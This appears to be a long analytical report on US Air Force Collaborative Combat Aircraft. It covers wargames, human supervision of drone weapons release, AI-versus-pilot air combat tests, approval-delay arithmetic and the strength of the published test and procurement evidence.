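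The teams asked for 45 percent more expendable drones than the organisers thought the Air Force might own in 2030. Their first plans could have used up every air-to-air missile in the region in less than a week. Two of the three teams responded by flying fewer missile-carrying drones and more jammers and decoys.

The missile shortage weakens one of the main arguments for loyal wingmen, which is that they give each pilot more missiles. A drone can bring missiles closer to the enemy and let a team fire more of them at once, but it does not increase the stockpile.

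The suppression team designed a cheaper way to put pressure on Chinese warships, a small loitering munition costing about $50,000. It asked for 2,000 of them, for a total of $100 million, about the cost of three CCAs at the current ceiling. The team hoped the ships' crews would use up their missiles on these and other cheap drones, but that would work only if the crews didn't rely on guns or jamming instead.

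The players also wanted some aircraft like those the Air Force is buying. Gunzinger wrote that three of the reusable types roughly matched the first CCAs in mission and price, and that the teams used more than 100 of them.

To get closer to the fighting, the teams based drones in southern Japan and the northern Philippines, within range of Chinese missiles. They judged it very risky to send crewed C-130 transports there once the war began, so they stored replacement drones at the bases in advance.

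### Who supervises drones that fly ahead?

Gunzinger reported that the players gave high priority to cheap drones that could work independently or support fighters, but were "not controlled closely by their pilots". In the sweep team's first wave, 140 drones flew into the most dangerous airspace with no crewed fighters among them.

The team planned to command these drones through two E-7 radar aircraft, with other drones relaying the messages. E-7s would have to stay 600–800 nautical miles (1,100–1,500 kilometres) from the Taiwan Strait to avoid Chinese weapons. The number of drones one pilot can manage would then matter less than the number of requests a team of controllers can handle. If 40 drones each found a target within five minutes and a controller needed 30 seconds to check each target, the checks would take 20 minutes of work, enough to fully occupy four controllers for those five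 minutes.

Gunzinger and colleagues call this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but they also say controllers would review the drones' sensor data before clearing them to attack. A human would be in the loop, as most people use the term, if controllers cleared each target, but on the loop at best if they cleared a drone to hunt for more targets. The organisers had told players to expect jamming to badly degrade long-distance links near Taiwan, so this choice would determine whether many of the drones could fire.

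The "aerial minefields" raise the same problem. Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone that waited for any KJ-500 and attacked it without an operator selecting that particular aircraft would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior approval.

Decoys, jammers and sensors need less of this supervision because they do not fire. The teams switched to them in 2024 because of the missile shortage, but the change would also have reduced the number of firing decisions. Someone would still have to make sure that the jammers did not interfere with friendly radios. A drone's role can also change in flight. The sweep team was prepared to steer drones that had run out of missiles or fuel into targets, which would require a new decision to attack.

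A group of players in 2022 wanted the drones to have the highest possible level of autonomy, while a similar group in 2023 mostly preferred "just enough" for the mission. Some players in 2023 worried about the expense, and others replied that the main cost is checking the software, which the Air Force can then copy to every drone.

Gunzinger and colleagues urged the Pentagon to let drones attack some approved types of target with no human in the loop, as some cruise missiles already do. The Air Force later promised that a human would decide on every weapon release. Under that rule, the first wave of drones could still draw enemy fire if its links failed, but it could not choose new targets. The institute did not play the battle both with and without that rule, so its games cannot be used to estimate how many more aircraft would be lost or targets missed because of it.

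### Later games and simulations

Gunzinger and Penney (2026), in *Rebuilding America's Air Force*, compared two possible American air forces defending Taiwan in 2035. One followed roughly the current path, and the other had extra funding for new aircraft. The players unanimously preferred the second, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. That force had more CCAs, but also more bombers and radar aircraft and a new fighter, the F-47, so the result doesn't show how much the drones contributed. Players could also be expected to choose the better-funded force, so a comparison at equal cost would have been more useful.

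In June 2026, the institute gave 70 players an even harder problem, with simultaneous crises in Europe, the Pacific and North America in 2036. Gunzinger and Penney reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict* (2026) that the players concluded the Air Force's planned modernisation would not be enough. The game left out Navy and Marine Corps combat aircraft, which probably made the shortage look worse. It was about how large the Air Force should be, and it did not isolate the value of crewed-uncrewed teams either.

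David Ochmanek ran a series of wargames on a war with China for the Joint Chiefs of Staff at RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. According to CSIS, he summed up the results by saying that the United States "gets its ass handed to it". The results are a reason to change the existing force, but they do not show that adding drones would reverse the outcome. The unpublished simulations that General Kunkel cited might help to show whether it would.

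Artificial intelligence may eventually make wargames more useful for measurement. Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a senior Air Force official had predicted on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform them. If software could play both sides competently, organisers could repeat a game many times, changing one assumption at a time.

### Who played, and what they had to gain

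Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* pointed out that the Mitchell Institute is sponsored by defence companies and affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for air power. The institute used the 2023 game to argue that the Air Force's budget should grow by 3 to 5 percent a year for a decade or more.

Drone makers also took part. In 2024, two of the three team leaders were Robert Winkler of Kratos and Curtis Wilson of General Atomics. Executives from both companies and Anduril later appeared on the institute's podcast to call for CCAs to enter service immediately, according to The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025).

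The players may still be right despite these interests. They rejected the most expensive drones, which was not an obvious choice for people hoping to sell drones, although it suited Kratos, which makes the low-cost XQ-58. They also agreed unanimously that drones should add to crewed fighters without replacing any. That conclusion served the most interests, but the institute never tested it against a force that had given up some fighters to pay for more drones.

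None of the games compared a human-commanded force with a fully autonomous one. The accounts of the 2023 and 2024 games do not describe a Chinese force with advanced autonomous wingmen.

Gunzinger and Penney defend their method on the grounds that the players included planners and aircrews who might have to fight such a war. In AFA's *How Big Should the Air Force Be?*, the institute's dean, David Deptula, made a similar case for the experts in its latest game, who had to work with realistic limits on aircraft and weapons. The 2024 exercise supports this argument, because the players discovered the missile shortage and changed their plans. Gunzinger has still called for the Air Force to follow such exercises with detailed modelling of threats and whole campaigns.

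CSIS was more cautious about whether CCA will give the United States an advantage. In 2024 it welcomed the program but left open whether the Air Force was changing fast enough and could keep the aircraft cheap. It also warned that a war fought with many cheap machines might suit China, the world's largest manufacturer, whose self-driving car technology is often better than America's. The players' plan to exhaust China's missiles with expendable drones would work only if the United States could replace the drones faster than China could replace the missiles.

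## Would a fully autonomous force beat a human-commanded team?

Nobody outside the programs can say whether a fully autonomous force would beat a human-commanded team, because none of the three has published a trial in which one fought the other. The nearest evidence comes from simulations of ground combat, contests between software and individual pilots, and calculations of how long it takes to approve a shot. It suggests that requiring human approval is only a slight disadvantage when the two sides fire from far apart, but could be a serious one at close range or when many targets appear at once.

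### Ground units that left their robots alone

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a simulation of army units equipped with robots, rather than of aircraft, from DARPA's System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit program. Smithsonian Magazine reports that people in some units kept interrupting the robots' decisions, which slowed those units enough for them to lose to companies with less human involvement. Researchers presented the results at an Army conference in October 2020.

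This supports the view that human control slows a force down, but the losing soldiers did more than approve shots. A commander who overrules a robot's route, position and choice of target adds a delay each time. The CCA plan leaves nearly all of those steps to software and has a person make the decision to fire. The winning companies also had some human involvement, so the simulations compared different levels of it and did not test a fully autonomous force. It would also help to know how often each side shot its own troops, since a unit that intervenes less might win faster but make more mistakes.

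### Software against pilots

In the air, most of the evidence comes from contests in which software flew one aircraft and a person flew the other.

| Test | Conditions | The human's part | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulator, close range, guns | Fly against the software | Software won 5–0 |
| X-62A, 2023 | Real jets, close range | Fly against the software | Withheld |
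| Gripen E, 2025 | Real jets, long range, simulated missiles | One pilot flew the opponent; another decided when to fire | No score |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Real jets, infrared sensor | Fly the target | 27 intercepts |

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials ended on 20 August 2020 with five simulated dogfights between an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, and software from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor. The software won all five, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the event.

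Fortune (2020) reported that Banger wore a virtual reality headset and that each aircraft had a weapon that worked like a laser beam instead of a gun. The contest therefore rewarded precise flying and aiming at short range. In one round, the software scored from just inside 3,000 feet (900 metres). DIGIT reports that the software had to stay within what a person could do in an F-16 and could not learn between rounds. Banger was able to learn and survived longer each time, but still lost.

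The simulator gave the software perfect information about its opponent, which no radar can provide. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the program, also suspected that the software might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", a quirk of the simulation that would not exist in real flight, according to The Next Web (2020). DARPA officials said at the time that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand it the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

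Three years later, in September 2023, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first test of its kind. The program made 21 flights, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to passes at 1,200 miles per hour (about 540 metres per second) with the aircraft less than half a mile apart. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

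Breaking Defense reported that officials withheld the win/loss ratio on national security grounds and said only that the software "performed well in general". Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Edwards Air Force Base that dogfighting was just "the problem to solve" so that engineers could start testing AI in the air. That is a reasonable goal for a safety program, and the flights met it. They are good evidence that software can fly a fighter hard without endangering anyone, but outsiders cannot use them to judge whether it fights better than a pilot.

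Dogfights are also unusual now. *The Future of Air Warfare*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, argues that better sensors and missiles have been moving air combat beyond visual range for decades, and that future battles are unlikely to include one-on-one gun duels.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested software in longer-range air combat. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Helsing's Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter on three flights over the Baltic Sea, the third against a Gripen D with a human pilot. The Gripen E's own sensors tracked the opponent, and Centaur manoeuvred and then signalled to the pilot aboard when to fire a simulated missile, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. The testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions, Airframer reports, so Centaur could not rely on one rehearsed solution.

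Saab (2025) announced that the manoeuvres and firing cues had worked, but did not say who would have won. Software flew the Gripen E and a person kept the decision to fire, so the aircraft was not fully autonomous. The US Air Force promises a similar arrangement for its CCAs.

### From dogfights to long-range combat in 2026

The 2026 tests addressed some of AlphaDogfight's weaknesses, especially its perfect information. In April, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the aircraft into position to attack. It made 27 such intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier agents had worked from simulated target data.

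But an intercept is only the start of a fight. Lockheed Martin did not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38's pilot tried to escape. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel program that tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. Software had flown the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres earlier in the year, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*.

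Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that by September, AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range were routine and combat beyond visual range was the next step. DARPA plans to use ordinary F-16s for this work, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The first was flying by July. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the program, told DARPA (2026) that AI could help people manage complex long-range fights but that "many hard questions remain" about how well it performs and how far to trust it.

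The CCA formation flight that Shield AI announced in November was a demonstration, not a scored contest. It took place on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*).

### Fighting the software or commanding it

Fighting against software is a different job from commanding it. Banger had to out-turn and out-aim a machine, tasks in which fast, exact control matters most. The commander of several wingmen chooses targets, decides which wingman to send and approves the shots, while software does the turning and aiming.

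The 5–0 result doesn't count against human-commanded teams, because they can use the same software. If software is better at dogfighting, that is a reason to let it fly the wingmen, as all the CCA plans already do. The result doesn't show that the software should also choose what to shoot.

In a few tests, a person has commanded AI-flown aircraft against simulated enemies. In Lockheed Martin's 2024 test, a battle manager assigned targets on a touchscreen, and two AI-flown L-29s worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons, according to the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024). The US Navy later ran a similar test off California, on 11 December. A virtual F/A-18 sent two real target drones, flown by Shield AI's Hivemind, to defend patrol areas against two simulated aircraft, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future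 collaborative combat aircraft*.

Both demonstrations showed that software can carry out a commander's orders during a mock battle. Neither included a second run in which the same aircraft fought alone, so they can't show whether the commander helped or got in the way. The October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a CCA had the same limitation.

### What does an approval cost?

The aircraft keep moving while a pilot decides whether to approve a shot. The distance they close in that time is:

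*distance closed = closing speed × delay*

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each. The gap between them closes at 600 metres per second, so it shrinks by 3 kilometres during an approval that takes five seconds. If four wingmen each need approval to fire at a different target and one pilot handles the requests in turn, the last approval comes after 20 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by 12 kilometres.

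How much this matters depends on how far apart the aircraft are when the shooting starts. The ranges of modern missiles are secret and change with height and speed, so the round figures used here are 80 kilometres for a shot beyond visual range and 10 kilometres for one within it.

| What the pilot approves | Last shot leaves after | Distance closed | Share of 80 km | Share of 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
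| One shot | 5 seconds | 3 km | 4% | 30% |
| Four shots in turn | 20 seconds | 12 km | 15% | More than all of it |
| Four shots together, after a longer check | 10 seconds | 6 km | 8% | 60% |

Now suppose the opponents are fully autonomous and fire at all four wingmen immediately. If their missiles average 1,000 metres per second and the wingmen keep flying towards them, the missiles take about 62 seconds to arrive from 80 kilometres and about 8 seconds from 10 kilometres.

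At 80 kilometres, all four wingmen can fire long before the enemy's missiles reach them, even if the pilot answers one request at a time, but at 10 kilometres only the first can fire in time. Approving the four shots together lets the last wingman fire ten seconds sooner but delays the first by five. That is worthwhile at 80 kilometres, but at 10 kilometres it means the enemy's missiles arrive before any wingman has fired.

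A human would not have time to approve each shot in a gun fight. At the speed of the X-62A's passes, two aircraft half a mile apart would meet in about a second and a half.

The pilot can reduce these losses. If the four targets are flying as one formation, the pilot might approve an attack on all of them in the same five seconds, which American rules allow for a specific group of targets. All four wingmen would then fire after losing 3 kilometres. The pilot can also decide while the wingmen are still moving into position. If a wingman needs 30 seconds to reach its firing point and the pilot answers within that time, it loses no distance waiting for approval, although the decision will be older when the wingman fires.

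An autonomous force also needs time to identify its targets, so the human-commanded team's penalty is the difference between the two sides' delays. Other advantages, such as earlier detection, may matter more. If the human-commanded team detects its opponents 20 kilometres farther out than they detect it, it gains 33 seconds at the same closing speed, enough for six five-second approvals.

### The case for speed

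People who expect autonomous forces to win usually cite reaction time first. A Chinese research team whose AI beat a human-piloted aircraft said AI-piloted aircraft can "completely outperform humans in terms of reaction speed", according to FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. The team also pointed out that hard turns, lack of oxygen and fear do not affect software.

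Those advantages apply mostly to flying, and a human-commanded wingman has them too. It can dodge a missile, turn on a jammer or change course on its own, and needs human approval only to fire its weapons. The reaction-time argument for full autonomy is therefore strongest in a close fight, where a few seconds decide who fires first. An air force that requires human approval to fire has a good reason to avoid such fights.

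Saturation is a bigger problem for human command. A pilot who needs five seconds for each approval can answer 12 requests a minute. If the wingmen send 20, the backlog grows by eight every minute, and many targets will have moved or fired before the pilot answers. Faster software on the wingmen would only make the queue longer. An enemy could cause this backlog on purpose by sending many cheap drones.

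Adding commanders or letting one approval cover a group would help. But real pilots may do worse than this calculation suggests, because people in the simulator studies already had trouble when two aircraft needed attention at once.

Jamming is also a bigger problem for a team that needs human approval to fire than for a fully autonomous force. Against an opponent that jams well, the team could lose more chances to fire because of lost links than because of slow decisions.

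### The case for judgement

The argument for human command starts with identifying targets. A force that fires faster gains nothing by hitting the wrong aircraft, and deception can make it waste missiles. Suppose 12 contacts approach, four fighters and eight decoys, and the defenders have 12 missiles that each hit half the time. An autonomous force that fires one missile at every contact will destroy two fighters on average. If a pilot could recognise all eight decoys, the team could fire three missiles at each fighter and destroy an average of 3.5.

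But if a decoy looks exactly like a fighter on radar, the pilot can recognise it only with information the software lacks, such as an intelligence report about how the enemy uses decoys. As software gets more of that information, the pilot's advantage may shrink.

People may also adapt better than software. Banger survived longer with each round of AlphaDogfight, which is a small sign that a pilot can learn an opponent's habits within minutes. But the organisers had forbidden the software to learn during the contest, so the result doesn't show whether software could have adapted too. An air force might impose a similar ban in war, because software that changes itself during a battle is no longer the version its testers approved.

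Reducing friendly losses is perhaps the best reason to keep a person involved. In the invented example used earlier, 10 of 1,000 requests to fire are for the wrong aircraft, and an attentive pilot catches eight of them. If all the mistaken targets were friendly and half the missiles would have hit, the pilot saves four aircraft. On losses alone, requiring approval is worthwhile if the team loses fewer than four aircraft because of the delay over those 1,000 requests. A distracted pilot who catches only one mistake saves half an aircraft on average, so even a small delay might cause more losses than the pilot prevents.

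A 2025 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that AI systems have their own errors and delays, and that people do not yet fully trust them. The errors are most relevant here, because a fault in shared software could affect every aircraft at once, while a hundred pilots will rarely make the same mistake on the same day.

The Air Force has not settled the matter either. In a 2025 journal article, Brown describes an "internal struggle" between leaders who want a largely autonomous combat force soon and others who doubt that fully autonomous tactical aircraft are feasible or wise. The service paused work on its new crewed fighter in July 2024, partly because of the cost and ostensibly because autonomous systems had improved, but resumed it in March 2025.

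A fully autonomous force probably has the advantage in a close fight, or in one with heavy jamming and few friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. Human command looks better at long range in crowded airspace, where a five-second check does little harm and a mistake could kill a crew. Many real battles would mix these conditions. A war over Taiwan, for example, could easily combine heavy jamming with crowded skies.

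### A wingman lost over Ukraine

Combat experience offers little evidence either way. No American CCA or Australian Ghost Bat is known to have fought, and in the best-known combat loss of a similar aircraft, Russia apparently destroyed its own.

On 5 October 2024, a Russian jet appears to have shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik drones near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is a stealthy drone the size of a fighter, weighing more than 20 tonnes and designed to work with the crewed Su-57. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and destroyed it to keep it out of enemy hands. Neither government had officially commented when the BBC published *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Many accounts identify the jet as an Su-57, but the video does not prove it, according to Jennings's *Ukraine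 conflict*.

The drone may have been on a combat mission, since searchers reportedly found the remains of a glide bomb in the wreckage. The other jet's role is less clear. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation expert, suggested that it was relaying signals from a ground base to extend the drone's range. If so, people on the ground were giving the orders, and the jet's pilot may not have been commanding the drone.

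If jamming caused the loss, a drone that could fly home by itself might have survived. That would justify better flight autonomy and reliable instructions for when the link is lost, which the CCA and Ghost Bat programs also need, but it wouldn't justify letting the drone choose its own targets. A software fault could equally have sent the drone off course, in which case more autonomy might have made things worse.

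The S-70 was also a prototype, one of about four. Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik*, updated in July 2026, takes the concept seriously but doubts the program's maturity. The loss of one immature aircraft to its own side, for a still unconfirmed reason, is almost no evidence of how a working team would fare against an enemy.

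## How strong is the published evidence?

The published evidence shows that the equipment can do its main tasks, but not how often it would succeed in combat. Most of the events were demonstrations or developmental tests. Operational tests are meant to predict performance in war, and none of the three programs has published one of a human-commanded team.

### Demonstrations, developmental tests and operational tests

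A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions the organisers choose. In a developmental test, engineers look for faults and check whether the equipment meets its specification. In an operational test, ordinary users carry out realistic missions against a realistic enemy, preferably with the version of the equipment the service will buy.

The same missile shot could be part of a demonstration, a developmental test or an operational test. It is a demonstration if a rehearsed team fires at a single drone on a clear day. It is a developmental test if engineers fire from several heights and speeds and measure how cleanly the missile leaves the aircraft. It is an operational test if airmen who don't know where the targets will appear have to find them among decoys while an opponent jams the radios.

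This table runs from the weakest kind of event to the strongest. The placing is a judgement, because organisers use the terms loosely.

| Kind of event | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Army howitzer runs, 2020; Ghost Bat missile shot, 2025; F-22 pilot directing a CCA, 2026 | Organisers chose the conditions |
| Developmental test | CCA software flights and both CCA missile shots, 2026 | No enemy |
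| Operational experiment | CCA exercises at Edwards and Creech, 2026 | Ordinary airmen took part, but the Air Force published no scores |
| Closest to an operational test | Capstone 6, 2026 | Active enemy and outside evaluators, but they mainly judged a network and have published no results |
| Operational test of a human-commanded team | None published | |

Officials use these words loosely. In announcing the July 2026 missile shot, the U.S. Air Force called it part of "developmental testing" but also quoted General White as saying that such tests provide "operational validation". AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) reports that the service described the Creech exercise as "a realistic operational environment". That description fits refuelling and arming aircraft at a temporary base, but the Air Force described no opponent trying to stop that work.

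ExecutiveGov describes a CCA test plan that combines the companies' own testing, independent assessments at Edwards, and operational evaluation by the Experimental Operations Unit. The unit's airmen are well placed to notice a confusing control or an awkward repair, but they are not independent, because the unit belongs to Air Combat Command, which wants the aircraft.

An event lower on the scale can still provide better evidence on a particular point. The Ghost Bat shot was a demonstration, but its missile was fired at a real aircraft. Both CCAs fired at digital targets, and the YFQ-44A's missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), so the American shots don't count as hits.

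### What does one hit prove?

One hit proves that the team can hit a target, but the true hit rate could still be low. If every shot has the same chance *p* of hitting, and the shots are independent, the chance that all of *n* shots hit is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 percent lower bound is the hit rate at which such a perfect run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

*pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)*

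| Shots, all of them hits | 95% lower bound on the hit rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The Ghost Bat's air-to-air record is in the first row. A team that hit only one target in twenty would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

This bound is pessimistic because it leaves out everything else people know about the system. Few engineers would expect a missile as well established as the AIM-120 to miss a lone drone 95 percent of the time. The new parts of the attack, such as passing the track between aircraft and getting approval in time, are more doubtful.

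The calculation also depends on the shots being alike. Twenty-nine hits on drones flying straight in clear weather would support a 90 percent hit rate under those conditions, but not against a fighter that turns, jams and shoots back. It would also be wrong to add the Turkish Kizilelma's hit to the Ghost Bat's and use the second row, because the aircraft, missile and command arrangements were different.

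It is also easy to run test shots that aren't independent of each other. If one radio fault can spoil every shot on a given day, ten shots on a good day are weaker evidence than ten spread over several months.

A single miss also cuts the lower bound sharply, from 74 percent for ten hits in ten shots to about 61 percent for nine. A count of successes is therefore of little use unless the organisers also publish every failed attempt.

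### What is missing from the public record?

The three programs have published very few of the numbers that would show how well a team fights.

| Missing result | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|
| How many CCAs one pilot can command in a fight | One F-22 pilot directed one CCA |
| Failed attempts | One CCA crash, and accounts of Army misfires without totals |
| Operator errors | Simulator studies from outside the three programs |
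| Performance under jamming | Anecdotes from Army exercises |
| Crewed wingmen flying the same mission | None |
| The same team without human approval | None |

The Air Force's plans already depend on some of these numbers. In 2023, an official described a notional fleet of 1,000 CCAs, assuming two for each of about 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The official made that assumption more than two years before a fighter pilot first directed a CCA in flight.

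The lack of comparison groups is the most serious gap. A 70 percent win rate in mock battles for a fighter with two CCAs would be poor if three crewed fighters won 90 percent, but excellent if they won 50 percent. Comparison with a team flying without human approval would show how many chances are missed because of the approval step and how many mistaken shots it prevents.

Operator errors are harder to count than misses because somebody has to decide what the pilot should have done. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But surveys can miss a decline in performance, as they did in the F/A-18 simulator study, so evaluators would need to record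 pilots' mistakes as well as their opinions.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew how much jamming a CCA could tolerate would know how much to use against it. But publishing the number of attempts and failures in a basic exercise would reveal much less and would let outsiders judge the successes more fairly.

### Who announced the results?

Most of the favourable results were reported by organisations with something to gain. Boeing announced the Ghost Bat's successes while looking for foreign buyers. Anduril, General Atomics and Shield AI announced theirs while competing for Air Force contracts. The services were asking for money to buy the equipment, and the Australian government announced the missile hit with a A$1.4 billion investment. The think tank behind the main wargames has defence companies among its sponsors.

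These interests are more likely to affect which events the organisations announce, and how much they claim for them, than to make the announcements false. A company would take a large risk by lying about a missile launch that dozens of government staff had watched. After the April exercise at Edwards, Anduril's Mark Shushnar said that starting such work six months after the first flight was "clear proof" that the company's early bets were paying off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. The date is good evidence that Anduril worked quickly, but not that its aircraft would be effective in combat.

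Much of what is known about failures came from reporters and soldiers who were there. Journalists described the misfires in Arizona and the overheating drones in the Mojave, and two military authors wrote about robots that moved beyond the range of their radio links. The Air Force and General Atomics did explain the April crash, and their account deserves some extra trust because it embarrassed both, although the crash would have been hard to keep quiet.

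### What do the official evaluators say?

Official evaluators have not yet published a judgement on whether CCA or the Ghost Bat works in combat.

DOT&E's latest annual report, from March 2026, has chapters on 18 Air Force programs but none on CCA. This is not very surprising, because the report covers the year to September 2025, and only one of the two prototypes had flown by then.

The results for other weapons are a reason for caution. DOT&E judged 4 of 11 systems operationally effective that year, meaning that they could do their missions in realistic conditions, compared with 89 of 167 (53 percent) over the previous nine years. It judged 3 of 13 systems operationally suitable, which covers matters such as reliability, safety and training, compared with 77 of 159 over the previous nine years.

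These systems are not a random sample, and in the latest year DOT&E judged four of the other seven partially effective. But if about half of the weapons that reach such an evaluation fall short, success in developmental testing is only weak evidence that a system will succeed in operational testing.

In 10 of its 28 system reports, DOT&E could not fully assess a weapon's performance because early fielding and early operational tests had not produced enough data. It rated 16 of 26 test efforts as adequate. The reasons for the shortfalls included equipment that differed from the fielded version, unrealistic conditions and a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

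The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, does not assess CCA separately among the 12 Air Force programs in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO's main concern is that the Pentagon starts fast programs before the technology is ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered a rapid route, meant to take at most five years, with immature technologies. GAO recommended that such programs start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

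CCA partly follows this advice, because the Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately from the airframe. But this does more to prevent delays to the airframe than delays in getting the team ready for war.

The Congressional Research Service's brief on CCAs, last updated in November 2025, suggested that Congress consider whether the Air Force had planned adequately for testing, buying and using them in large numbers. It also noted that the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted a report on whether the Experimental Operations Unit duplicates other testing. Some duplication might be worth paying for if it gives Congress a second opinion.

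The Australian National Audit Office is still gathering evidence for its audit, *Development and delivery of the MQ-28A Ghost Bat capability*, and is accepting contributions from the public until 31 January 2027. It proposes to examine whether the Defence Department set up an effective process for acquiring the aircraft and managed its partnership with industry well. Favourable findings on both would not show how well the Ghost Bat fights.

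The audit office has also had trouble publishing other defence projects' results. The Australian National Audit Office's *2024–25 Major Projects Report* (2025), which covers 21 projects, lists the delay to a new air and missile defence command system only as "NFP" (not for publication). The Nightly's *Albanese Government push to hide embarrassing defence project failures overturned* describes a dispute in 2026 over whether to scrap this yearly report. The auditors had originally suggested ending it, citing a lack of resources and growing secrecy in the Defence Department.

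### Should the Air Force buy before testing is complete?

The Air Force placed its June 2026 production order four months ahead of schedule. Neither CCA had yet fired a missile, no fighter pilot had commanded either aircraft, and the YFQ-42A had resumed flying less than a month earlier, after the April crash. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, quoted the service as saying that both designs "meet rigorous mission requirements" and described the program as still deep in development. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the contracts cover engineering development as well as production.

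The objection to buying this early is that later tests may uncover faults in aircraft the Air Force has already paid for. If a fault cost a hypothetical $2 million per aircraft to correct, fixing 20 aircraft would cost $40 million and fixing 150 would cost $300 million. A large order also makes a disappointing design harder to cancel, because factories, jobs and squadrons by then depend on it.

DOT&E raised a similar objection to the Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed refuelling aircraft. It found too little data to support a production decision, because the Navy had not completed an adequate operational assessment with aircraft and a ground station representative of the production versions. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2025) reports that GAO had warned that starting production before finishing tests on representative aircraft risked "cost increases and further delays".

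Colonel Helfrich has given the Air Force's main reply. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, he defended an early "85% solution" over a late perfect one. After the April crash, he said the Air Force preferred to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. In other words, he would rather lose or repair an uncrewed prototype now than have crews go to war without the aircraft or with undiscovered faults in it.

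The crash supports part of this argument, because it exposed a serious fault without hurting anyone. Early use by ordinary airmen is also close to what auditors have asked for. In a separate review of weapons testing, GAO recommended involving testers sooner, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuous feedback from users. GAO has also criticized slow programs, and found that the Pentagon's largest ones now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

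But this argument supports testing early more than buying early. An air force can give prototypes to its airmen without ordering 150 more. Buying early reduces the risk in combat only if the Air Force finds and fixes serious faults before crews have to rely on the aircraft; otherwise, the crews bear the risk.

A small first order is easier to defend. Evaluators need production aircraft for realistic tests, and Anduril said its first production aircraft would support "continued testing, validation, and, ultimately, operational fielding". Factories also take time to build up, so waiting for every result could leave the Air Force with a proven design and very few aircraft. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes about $1.4 billion for development alongside nearly $1 billion for procurement.

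The published evidence supports a large order less well than a small one. In March 2026, before either CCA type had fired a missile, General White said officials were already reconsidering how many to build, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. By September, the plan was for at least 500 by 2032. The Air Force can still limit the risk by keeping the first batches small and making each larger one depend on operational test results, but it has not published the results it would require before ordering more.
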